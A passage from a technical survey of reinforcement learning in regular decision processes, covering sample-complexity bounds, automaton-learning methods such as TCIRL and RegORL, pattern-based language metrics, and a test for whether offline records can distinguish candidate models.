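(|A| *n̂* |Σ| / ρη) × (1/μ² + *n̂*² |Σ|² |A|² R² / ((1 − γ)⁶ ε²)),

apart from constants and logarithms. Here |A| is the number of actions, |Σ| is the number of possible symbols and R is the largest reward. The theorem presents this as a number of actions, but in the proof it is the number of episodes, each averaging 10*n̂* actions.

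The fraction at the front reflects how long it takes to see every transition from every state. The term 1/μ² reflects how much experience the agent needs to tell states apart, and it is 100 times as large for a corridor with probabilities of 0.52 and 0.48 as for one with 0.7 and 0.3. The last term reflects how much experience the agent needs to estimate the probabilities accurately enough to plan with them. Raising the discount factor γ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies this term by a million.

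These bounds are far too large to be practical estimates. For a ten-column corridor with enemy probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, a discount factor of 0.9, an error of 0.1 and 95% confidence, the constants in the proof give about a billion episodes for telling the states apart and 6 × 10^20 for estimating the probabilities. If no limit on the number of states is known, the agent tries limits of 1, 2, 3 and so on, discarding its data each time, and the bound then includes 1/μ^10 and 1/(1 − γ)^30.

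A better algorithm might reduce these exponents, but Ronca and De Giacomo prove that no algorithm can eliminate the dependence on any of the seven quantities if noisy parity functions are hard to learn. A parity function outputs 1 if an odd number of the bits in a secret subset of its input are 1. In the noisy version, the learner sees random inputs with their outputs, but some outputs are wrong. Cryptographers commonly assume that no efficient algorithm can learn the function from such data.

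The proof encodes this puzzle as an RDP. The agent sees *m* random bits one at a time and earns a reward if it then guesses the parity of the secret subset. Afterwards it sees the answer, which is sometimes wrong. The automaton needs only about two states for each bit because it only tracks the parity so far. But the two states at a given step differ only in the answer that follows the remaining random bits. With 20 bits left, any particular continuation has a probability below one in a million from either state, so the distinguishability is tiny. Because the other quantities stay moderate, an algorithm that did not depend on distinguishability would solve the parity problem efficiently.

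Simpler examples cover the other six without the cryptographic assumption. The one for reachability is a chain of steps, each of which ends the episode half the time. If the chain has 30 steps, about one episode in a billion reaches the end, and the agent must get there to learn which action earns the reward.

### Exploring with an unfinished automaton

No agent can do better in that chain, because its actions make no difference. In other processes, random actions almost never reach a state that the agent could easily reach on purpose. Ronca and colleagues therefore used the partly learned automaton to guide the agent's exploration.

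The agent learns a Markov abstraction, a function that assigns each history to one of finitely many states. For every action, histories assigned to the same state have the same probabilities of next observations and rewards. In an RDP, the function that maps each history to its automaton state is a Markov abstraction. Within the part of the automaton that it has already learned, the agent uses RMax, a standard algorithm for MDPs that treats unfamiliar actions as highly rewarding until it has tried them often enough. RMax either finds a near-optimal policy within the known part or reaches a candidate state at its edge. From there the agent acts at random until the episode ends, which supplies the data for deciding whether to merge the candidate with a known state or accept it as new. The combined method has a PAC guarantee if both of its components do.

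Ronca and colleagues tested it in seven domains, with five training runs for each agent. Five of the domains are small, each a slot machine with several arms or a short corridor, and the other two are grids. In most of them, a number *k* sets the difficulty.

| Domain | How the past matters | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Enemy corridor | the enemies' probabilities swap after a collision | solved at lengths up to 64 |
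| Flickering grid | a fifth of observations are blank, so the agent must work out its position | optimal after about 500,000 episodes |
| Reset-rotating bandit | the arms' probabilities shift after a win and return to the start after a loss | better than random exploration |
| Rotating bandit | the arms' probabilities shift after every win | slow convergence |
| Cheat bandit | a secret sequence of *k* pulls makes all later pulls pay the maximum | slow convergence |
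| Malfunctioning bandit | the best arm pays nothing for one turn after every *k* pulls | slow, and no convergence for *k* = 5 |
| Rotating maze | the agent's orientation turns by 90 degrees every *k* actions | no convergence for *k* = 2 or 3 |

The reset-rotating bandit shows most clearly why guided exploration helps. A random agent seldom wins several times in a row, so it seldom sees the later states. An agent that already knows the first few states can win on purpose and continue from there.

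Ronca and colleagues attribute the poor results in the last four domains to low distinguishability, which falls further as *k* rises. In the malfunctioning bandit, for example, the automaton must count pulls of the best arm. An arm that has been pulled once behaves like one that has been pulled twice until one of them fails, and a random agent is unlikely to produce any particular sequence of pulls that would reveal the difference. In the three domains where the method did well, distinguishability is high and doesn't depend on *k*. This pattern supports their explanation, but the domains also differ in other ways, and no experiment varied distinguishability alone.

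The new method did better than Abadi and Brafman's published results on the rotating bandit but worse on the malfunctioning bandit and the rotating maze, so its PAC guarantee did not ensure better performance on small problems. Ronca and colleagues also compared their method with a 2019 method that learns reward machines, and neither converged in the other's domains. They again attribute their own method's failures to low distinguishability. They suggest that the other method may have failed because it relies on local search, which improves a machine through small changes and can get stuck.

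### Learning to act when the automaton is given

Finding the automaton is only part of the difficulty. In the experiments in *Regular Decision Processes for Grid Worlds* (Lenaers and van Otterlo, 2021), the agent receives the automaton states from the environment and only has to learn how to act. It estimates the value of an action from the total reward that followed it in complete episodes. Each experiment had 50 runs of 1,000 episodes, with at most 50 steps per episode.

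The first experiment rewarded the agent for visiting certain cells in order. For the two goals with the longest routes, success fell steeply when the grid grew from 3×3 to 4×4, and at 7×7 the agent had almost no chance of finding a near-optimal policy. The second experiment added small rewards for getting closer to an accepting state of the automaton. On a 5×5 grid, the agent's average return was much higher with these rewards than without them, when it hardly ever reached the goal. The automaton can therefore help the agent learn as well as remember, because it shows how much of the task remains.

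In the third experiment, a filter removed any action that would lead into a forbidden cell. The agent never entered the cell, but it learned less well even though it had fewer states to explore. Lenaers and van Otterlo suggest this happened because the agent could now reach the goal from only one neighbouring cell instead of two.

The last experiment made a transition depend on history. Moving east from a particular cell normally succeeded with probability 0.8, but only with probability 0.1 if the agent had just arrived from the west. This change added one state to the product MDP and made learning much harder. Some of the difficulty may come from the task itself being harder, because an agent on the direct route now usually fails on its first attempt to move east from that cell.

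### Using events that reveal the hidden state

The automaton-learning methods above compare frequencies to decide whether histories belong together, which takes many samples when the differences are small. In September 2026, Corazza, Kaminskyi and colleagues proposed TCIRL in *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning*, for a special class of RDPs in which a single event can show whether two histories belong together. In this class, the world has two phases and switches permanently from the first to the second when the history meets a hidden LTLf condition. The reward depends only on the current step.

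In their main example, an agent treats a patient while moving around a 5×5 grid. Symptoms tend to get worse in the first phase and better in the second. The second phase begins once the agent has visited gene sites 1, 2, 1 and 4 in that order, possibly with other visits in between. The agent can also give a medicine that relieves symptoms immediately, but giving a second dose too soon ends the episode.

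The method needs two kinds of event, called markers, each of which can happen in only one phase. In the example, symptoms can increase only in the first phase, and a recovery without medicine can happen only in the second. An agent that sees either marker therefore knows which phase the world was in just before it.

The agent starts with an automaton of one state, which predicts that the switch never happens. It learns to act by Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action in each state and updates the estimate after every step. For Q-learning, a state is the agent's observation combined with the current state of its automaton. If a marker in a completed episode contradicts the automaton, the agent stores the episode and builds a new automaton from all its stored episodes.

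The agent builds the automaton with a SAT solver, a program that looks for true-or-false values that satisfy a list of logical constraints. The variables represent facts such as "this symbol leads from state 2 to state 3" and "state 3 belongs to the second phase". The constraints require the automaton to agree with every stored marker and never to return to the first phase. The solver tries automata with one state, then two, then three, until it finds a solution, so the result is always a smallest automaton that fits the evidence. The agent then carries over its value estimates from similar states of the old automaton to the new one.

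Corazza and colleagues prove that, with probability 1, the automaton eventually gives the correct phase for every history that can occur before an episode ends, and that the policy then converges to an optimal one. Each contradiction rules out an automaton for good, and there are only finitely many automata no larger than the correct one. As long as the agent keeps exploring, it will eventually meet any contradiction that remains. Unlike a PAC guarantee, the theorem puts no limit on how long this takes.

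The theorem also requires episodes long enough to expose every wrong automaton. A length equal to the number of observed states times the square of the number of automaton states is always enough, which is about 62,500 steps for the patient example. In the experiments, episodes lasted at most 100 steps, but the agent still found the correct five-state automaton in all 50 training runs. It revised its automaton 2.2 times on average, and never after the first 80,000 of the 500,000 training steps.

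In the second test, a traffic problem, the hidden switch is harmful. The agent moves a red light along a road with three intersections. If it alternates between holding and moving the light three times in a row, it attracts extra traffic for the rest of the episode. The table gives the average return at the end of training.

| Agent | Patient | Traffic |
|---|---|---|
| TCIRL | 83.6 | 64.2 |
| Q-learning with the correct automaton from the start | 83.7 | 64.3 |
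| Neural network that sees the last four steps | 38.1 | 46.1 |
| Q-learning without an automaton | 32.0 | 21.2 |

TCIRL did about as well as an agent that knew the automaton from the start. The traffic result is weaker evidence that an agent needs an automaton. Corazza and colleagues found a fixed cycle of actions that requires remembering only the last four steps and earns 63.2, compared with 68.3 for the best possible policy, so the neural network did badly for some reason other than its short memory.

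These results require someone to know enough about the world to name the markers before learning starts. In the experiments, the designers also limited the automaton's input to events that could be part of the hidden condition, such as visits to particular cells. The method also assumes the switch is permanent, so it doesn't cover processes that move back and forth, such as the enemy corridor. Brafman and De Giacomo's winter road meets neither requirement. The ice melts, and no single drive shows whether the road was icy or merely wet, because a car can arrive safely or damaged on either.

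## Can it be learned from records alone?

In offline reinforcement learning, the learner must find a good policy from a fixed dataset of past episodes, without collecting any more. An unknown behaviour policy chose the actions in those episodes. The learner can't test whether two histories lead to the same automaton state by trying actions after each one. It can tell the histories apart only if the behaviour policy happened to take actions after both that reveal a difference.

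### From records to a policy

In 2023, Cipollone, Jonsson and colleagues, in *Provably Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning in Regular Decision Processes*, presented RegORL, the first offline algorithm for RDPs with a PAC guarantee. Every episode has the same number of steps, H. The algorithm has four stages:

1. It splits the episodes into two halves.
2. It learns an automaton from the first half by merging states whose recorded continuations look alike, as the online methods do. It builds the automaton one time step at a time and compares only states that belong to the same step.
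3. It runs the automaton over the second half and replaces each observation with the automaton's state, leaving the actions and rewards as they were.
4. It passes the relabelled episodes to any offline method for ordinary MDPs.

For example, suppose pressing a button makes a cookie appear in either a green room or a blue room, and the agent sees only the room it is in. If the agent has already found the green room empty, the third stage turns the observation "hallway" into the state "hallway, cookie in the blue room". Cipollone and colleagues prove that the relabelled episodes have the same probabilities as episodes from an ordinary MDP, so the MDP method's guarantee also holds for the RDP.

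The proof assumes that the behaviour policy depends on history only through the automaton state. Real records may not meet this condition. If two operators with different habits produced them, the early actions in an episode would help predict which operator was acting, and therefore what would happen later. Two histories could then lead to the same automaton state but have different continuations, and the algorithm might wrongly assign them to different states.

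### What the records must contain

RegORL needs coverage: the behaviour policy must take every action in every automaton state with positive probability. A variant that doesn't try to resolve rarely visited states requires only that the behaviour policy sometimes does whatever an optimal policy would do. The concentrability coefficient C measures how well the records meet this requirement. Each combination of automaton state, action and observation at a given step has one probability under the optimal policy and another under the behaviour policy. C is the largest ratio of the first to the second. If an optimal policy produces some combination in half of its episodes and the behaviour policy produces it in one episode out of 100, C is at least 50.

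The algorithm also needs distinguishability, μ, to be above zero. It is defined as for online learning, except that it uses probabilities under the behaviour policy and compares only states at the same step.

To learn the automaton, RegORL needs a number of episodes that grows, apart from constants and logarithms, in proportion to

H / (d μ²)

where d is the probability of the rarest combination of state, action and observation that the behaviour policy ever produces at a given step. The 2023 paper gave a smaller bound, √H / (d μ). Deb, Cipollone and colleagues (2025), in *Offline RL in Regular Decision Processes*, found a mistake in its proof, and correcting it multiplies the bound by √H/μ. This later paper is by the same four researchers and Ahana Deb.

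Learning the policy takes further data. With the MDP method that Cipollone and colleagues chose, the amount needed grows like H³QC/ε², where Q is the number of automaton states and ε is the allowed error. Each half of the dataset must be large enough for its purpose, so RegORL needs twice the larger of the two amounts. The allowed error affects only the amount needed for the policy, because the algorithm tries to recover the complete automaton even when a rough policy would be enough.

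Cipollone and colleagues also prove a lower bound. In the worst case, the dataset must grow at least in proportion to

H/μ₁ + CH²/ε²

With less data, there are RDPs on which any algorithm that returns a deterministic policy has at least a one in four chance of exceeding the allowed error. The hard cases combine the noisy parity puzzle with a choice between two slot-machine arms. In this bound, μ₁ measures distinguishability by adding up the differences in probability over all continuations, whereas μ counts only the largest single difference. Since μ₁ can be vastly larger than μ, the lower bound does not rule out an algorithm that needs far less data than RegORL.

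### Why longer corridors need more data

The two measures can differ widely in the T-maze, the corridor maze described earlier, where a cue at the start shows which way to turn at the end. In their 2025 version, Deb and colleagues add noise by making each corridor cell produce one of two meaningless observations with equal probability. Under the behaviour policy, the agent always walks straight to the junction and turns up or down at random.

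After the cue, the two possible automaton states differ only in which turn will earn the reward. An algorithm that compares individual continuations must therefore follow them to the junction. One continuation is a particular series of corridor observations followed by an upward turn and a reward. In a corridor of N cells, it involves N − 1 random observations and one random turn, so its probability is at most 2^−N. This makes μ about one in a thousand for ten cells and one in a million for twenty, so the factor 1/μ² in the data requirement rises from about a million to about a trillion.

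The records nevertheless contain an obvious difference between the cues, since an upward turn always earns the reward after one and never after the other. RegORL misses this difference because it splits the evidence among all the possible series of corridor observations. The measure μ₁ combines this evidence and stays large at any corridor length, but estimating it accurately would require the probabilities of exponentially many continuations.

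### Comparing patterns

Deb and colleagues instead compare the probabilities of simple patterns. Each pattern is a set of continuations, such as all those in which the agent at some point turns upward and receives a reward. This pattern has probability 0.5 if the goal is above the junction and 0 if it is below, whatever the length of the corridor. The distance between two automaton states is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any pattern on a chosen list. They call this distance a language metric, because a set of sequences is called a language in automata theory.

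In the 2024 version of the work, Deb and colleagues used a maze without noise, in which the agent moves at random and may return to the start. The single continuation that best distinguishes the two automaton states is a direct walk back to the cue. From the sixth cell, they put its probability at 0.5⁶, or about 1.6%, and this probability shrinks exponentially as the corridor gets longer. The pattern "this cue appears somewhere" holds whichever route the agent takes to the cue. Its probability is 0 in one state and approaches 1 in the other as the episode gets longer.

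Two limits determine the list of patterns: how many parts of a step (action, observation and reward) a pattern may specify, and how many such steps it may require in order, with gaps allowed between them. The main experiments used patterns that specify any combination of the three parts of a single step. With four actions, five observations and two rewards, there are 89 such patterns, compared with about 10^16 possible ten-step continuations.

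The bound for learning the automaton then contains the logarithm of the number of patterns instead of H, and μ becomes the distinguishability that the patterns provide. For a ten-cell corridor and a 5% chance of error in each estimate, the proof's reasoning requires about 260 recorded continuations from each of two states to tell them apart. The same reasoning requires more than 300 million for RegORL's test.

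These savings depend on choosing a suitable list. Suppose the next two observations are always "left, right" from one state and "right, left" from another, and nothing else differs. Every one-step pattern has the same probability from both states, so the algorithm merges them. Two-step patterns would separate them, but the number of two-step patterns is roughly the square of the number of one-step patterns. The method also can't help with states that the behaviour policy rarely reaches.

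### Saving memory

Deb and colleagues also tried to reduce the memory needed for the original comparison of individual continuations by using a count-min-sketch, a small table of counters. Each row has its own random rule that assigns every possible continuation to one of the columns. When a continuation occurs, the program adds one to its counter in every row. To estimate how often the continuation occurred, the program reads those counters and takes the smallest. Different continuations can share a counter, which can make a count too high but never too low, so the smallest counter is the closest to the true count.

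The paper's formulas give a table of 40 rows and 61 columns for 10,000 recorded continuations of ten steps, a 5% chance of failure, and 40 possible combinations of action, observation and reward at each step. These 2,440 counters replace up to 10,000 separate counts. The table saves memory but not time, because the program still has to check exponentially many continuations. The error guarantee also doesn't extend to most lists of patterns, because one continuation can match several patterns, so the counts add up to more than the number of continuations.

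### How the methods performed

Deb and colleagues tested both methods in five small domains against FlexFringe, an existing program for learning probabilistic automata. FlexFringe uses heuristics that improve its performance but invalidate the theoretical guarantees. Each cell in the table lists the results for FlexFringe, the count-min-sketch and the patterns, in that order. The highest possible reward is 4 in the T-maze and 1 in the other domains.

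| Domain (steps per episode) | Average reward | Automaton states | Learning time in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enemy corridor (5) | 1.0; 1.0; 1.0 | 11; 11; 11 | 0.03; 0.3; 0.01 |
| T-maze without noise (5) | 0.0; 4.0; 4.0 | 29; 104; 18 | 0.11; 10.1; 0.26 |
| Cookie rooms (9) | 1.0; 1.0; 1.0 | 220; 116; 91 | 0.36; 6.05; 0.08 |
| Cheese maze (6) | 0.69; 0.4; 0.87 | 669; 1,158; 1,178 | 19.28; 207.4; 12.11 |
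| Mini-hall (15) | 0.33; no result; 0.86 | 897; no result; 6,098 | 25.79; over 1,800; 29.90 |

The pattern method earned at least as much reward as the others in every domain. It also produced the largest automata in the cheese maze and the mini-hall, where many positions look alike. This is partly because it can't learn automata with loops, so it needs a new copy of each situation at every time step. FlexFringe can learn loops, and Deb and colleagues report that it earns more than the pattern method in the cheese maze when episodes are longer.

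Deb and colleagues also varied the length of the noisy T-maze, with only 100 episodes of data for each run. The pattern method's running time grew linearly with corridor length, up to 100 cells, and its automata stayed close to the smallest possible size. The count-min-sketch method's running time grew exponentially, and beyond 15 steps its 20 runs took more than 1,800 seconds. These results agree with the theory, though the T-maze is also the example that motivated the patterns.

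### When more data cannot help

The guarantees for both methods assume that μ is above zero, but neither method provides a way to check this. Murjani and Patel ask whether any amount of data collected under a given behaviour policy could show which of two candidate models is right. In their example, a freight planner avoids a route for one period after each late delivery on it. The records contain many late deliveries but can't show whether lateness carries over into the next period, because the planner never uses the route in that period.

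Their main example is a maze with two actions, "wait" and "run", and two observations, "left" and "right". One model of the maze has memory. Its automaton has three states, a starting state and one for each possible first observation (the cue). The other model has a single state and no memory. In both models, waiting produces "left" or "right" with equal probability. After the first observation, running always produces the cue again in the model with memory, but in the model without memory it still produces either observation with equal probability.

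Suppose the behaviour policy always waits. Both models then assign the same probability, 2^−T, to any record of T observations. By Bayes' rule, the odds between two models after seeing data are the prior odds times the ratio of the probabilities the models assign to the data. That ratio is always 1 here, so no number of episodes changes the odds, even though the policy visits every state of the model with memory and reaches each of the two cue states half the time.

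Suppose the agent waits, sees "left", runs and sees "left" again. The model with memory assigns this record a probability of 1/2 × 1, and the other assigns it 1/2 × 1/2. Even odds become 2 to 1 in favour of memory, and ten such records would make them 1,024 to 1. A single record with "right" after "left" would rule out the model with memory.

RegORL's full coverage condition excludes this case, because it requires the behaviour policy to sometimes take every action in every state. Such a policy will sometimes perform any experiment that fits into an episode, though perhaps too rarely to be useful. The danger is greatest when the records come from a fixed rule, like the freight planner's, that never takes certain actions in certain situations.

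### A test for missing experiments

Murjani and Patel's test, PEC, runs both automata on the same history and tracks the pair of states they are in. It starts from the two initial states and explores every pair that the behaviour policy's actions can lead to. At each pair, it checks whether the models predict the same observation probabilities for every action the policy might take. If they agree at every reachable pair, they give the same probability to every possible record, so no amount of data can distinguish them. Otherwise, PEC returns the nearest pair where they disagree and the action for which their predictions differ.

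In the two-action maze, the search covers three state pairs and finds no disagreement about waiting. If the search also allows running, PEC finds a disagreement once the model with memory has stored a cue, and it identifies "run" as the missing experiment. The search time is proportional to the product of the numbers of state pairs, actions and observations, and doesn't depend on episode length.

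Murjani and Patel ran PEC on 3,700 pairs of models and compared its answers with a brute-force check of all histories up to a fixed length. The answers always agreed. For a product with 1,001,000 state pairs, PEC took 4.65 seconds to certify that the data could not separate the models. They then computed RegORL's distinguishability exactly in four small environments, and in all four PEC found that the records could not separate the two candidate models.

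| Environment | Behaviour policy | μ in the records | μ after adding the missing experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-action maze | always waits | 0 | 1/2 |
| Rotating bandit | always pulls the first arm | 0 | 1/4 |
| Cheat bandit | never pulls the third arm | 0 | 1/24 |
| Rotating maze | never moves | no two states to compare | 9/256 |

RegORL's distinguishability assumption therefore fails in three of the four environments. It holds in the rotating maze, but only because an agent that never moves reaches just one automaton state at each step. A positive μ can also be too small to help. In a family of corridors where the missing experiment lies at the far end, μ falls by a factor of four with each extra room, even after the agent starts to perform the experiment, so each room multiplies the 1/μ² factor in the corrected bound by 16.

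More exploration doesn't always supply the missing experiment. In the cheat bandit, the secret sequence is the second arm followed by the third, so an agent that never pulls the third arm can't complete it, and neither can one that always does. A search that picked each action for its immediate information also failed, because neither pull reveals anything alone, but a search over whole sequences succeeded. In these four environments, uniformly random actions separated the models about as well as a designed experiment. In the corridors, a random agent performs a d-step experiment with probability of about 2^−d, or one in 256 for eight steps.

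PEC compares two given models. It doesn't search a whole class of automata, so it can't establish that no other model fits the records equally well. Murjani and Patel leave that problem open. PEC also requires the models' exact probabilities. If these are estimated from data, the test must ignore small differences, and it is reliable only if the estimation errors are less than a quarter of the smallest real difference.

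### Inferring a reward from logs

Because Murjani and Patel treat the reward as part of the observation, their results also apply to rewards that depend on history, as long as the logs record the rewards and there are finitely many possible values. Suppose a robot has delivered coffee to Ann only when she was waiting for a cup, and its logs show a reward of 10 for each delivery. The logs fit two rules equally well. One rewards only the first delivery after each request, and the other rewards every delivery after Ann's first request. More logs of the same kind can't change the odds between these rules, but delivering one extra cup without a new request would show which is correct.

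The choice of rule affects what a robot should do. If bringing a cup reduces the reward by 2, a robot that accepts the second rule will keep bringing Ann coffee forever. Cipollone and colleagues note that most offline methods with proven guarantees for MDPs are pessimistic, meaning that they assign low values to actions the records cover poorly. A pessimistic robot would not bring the extra cups. This is the right decision under the first rule, but under the second the robot misses a net reward of 8 per extra cup.
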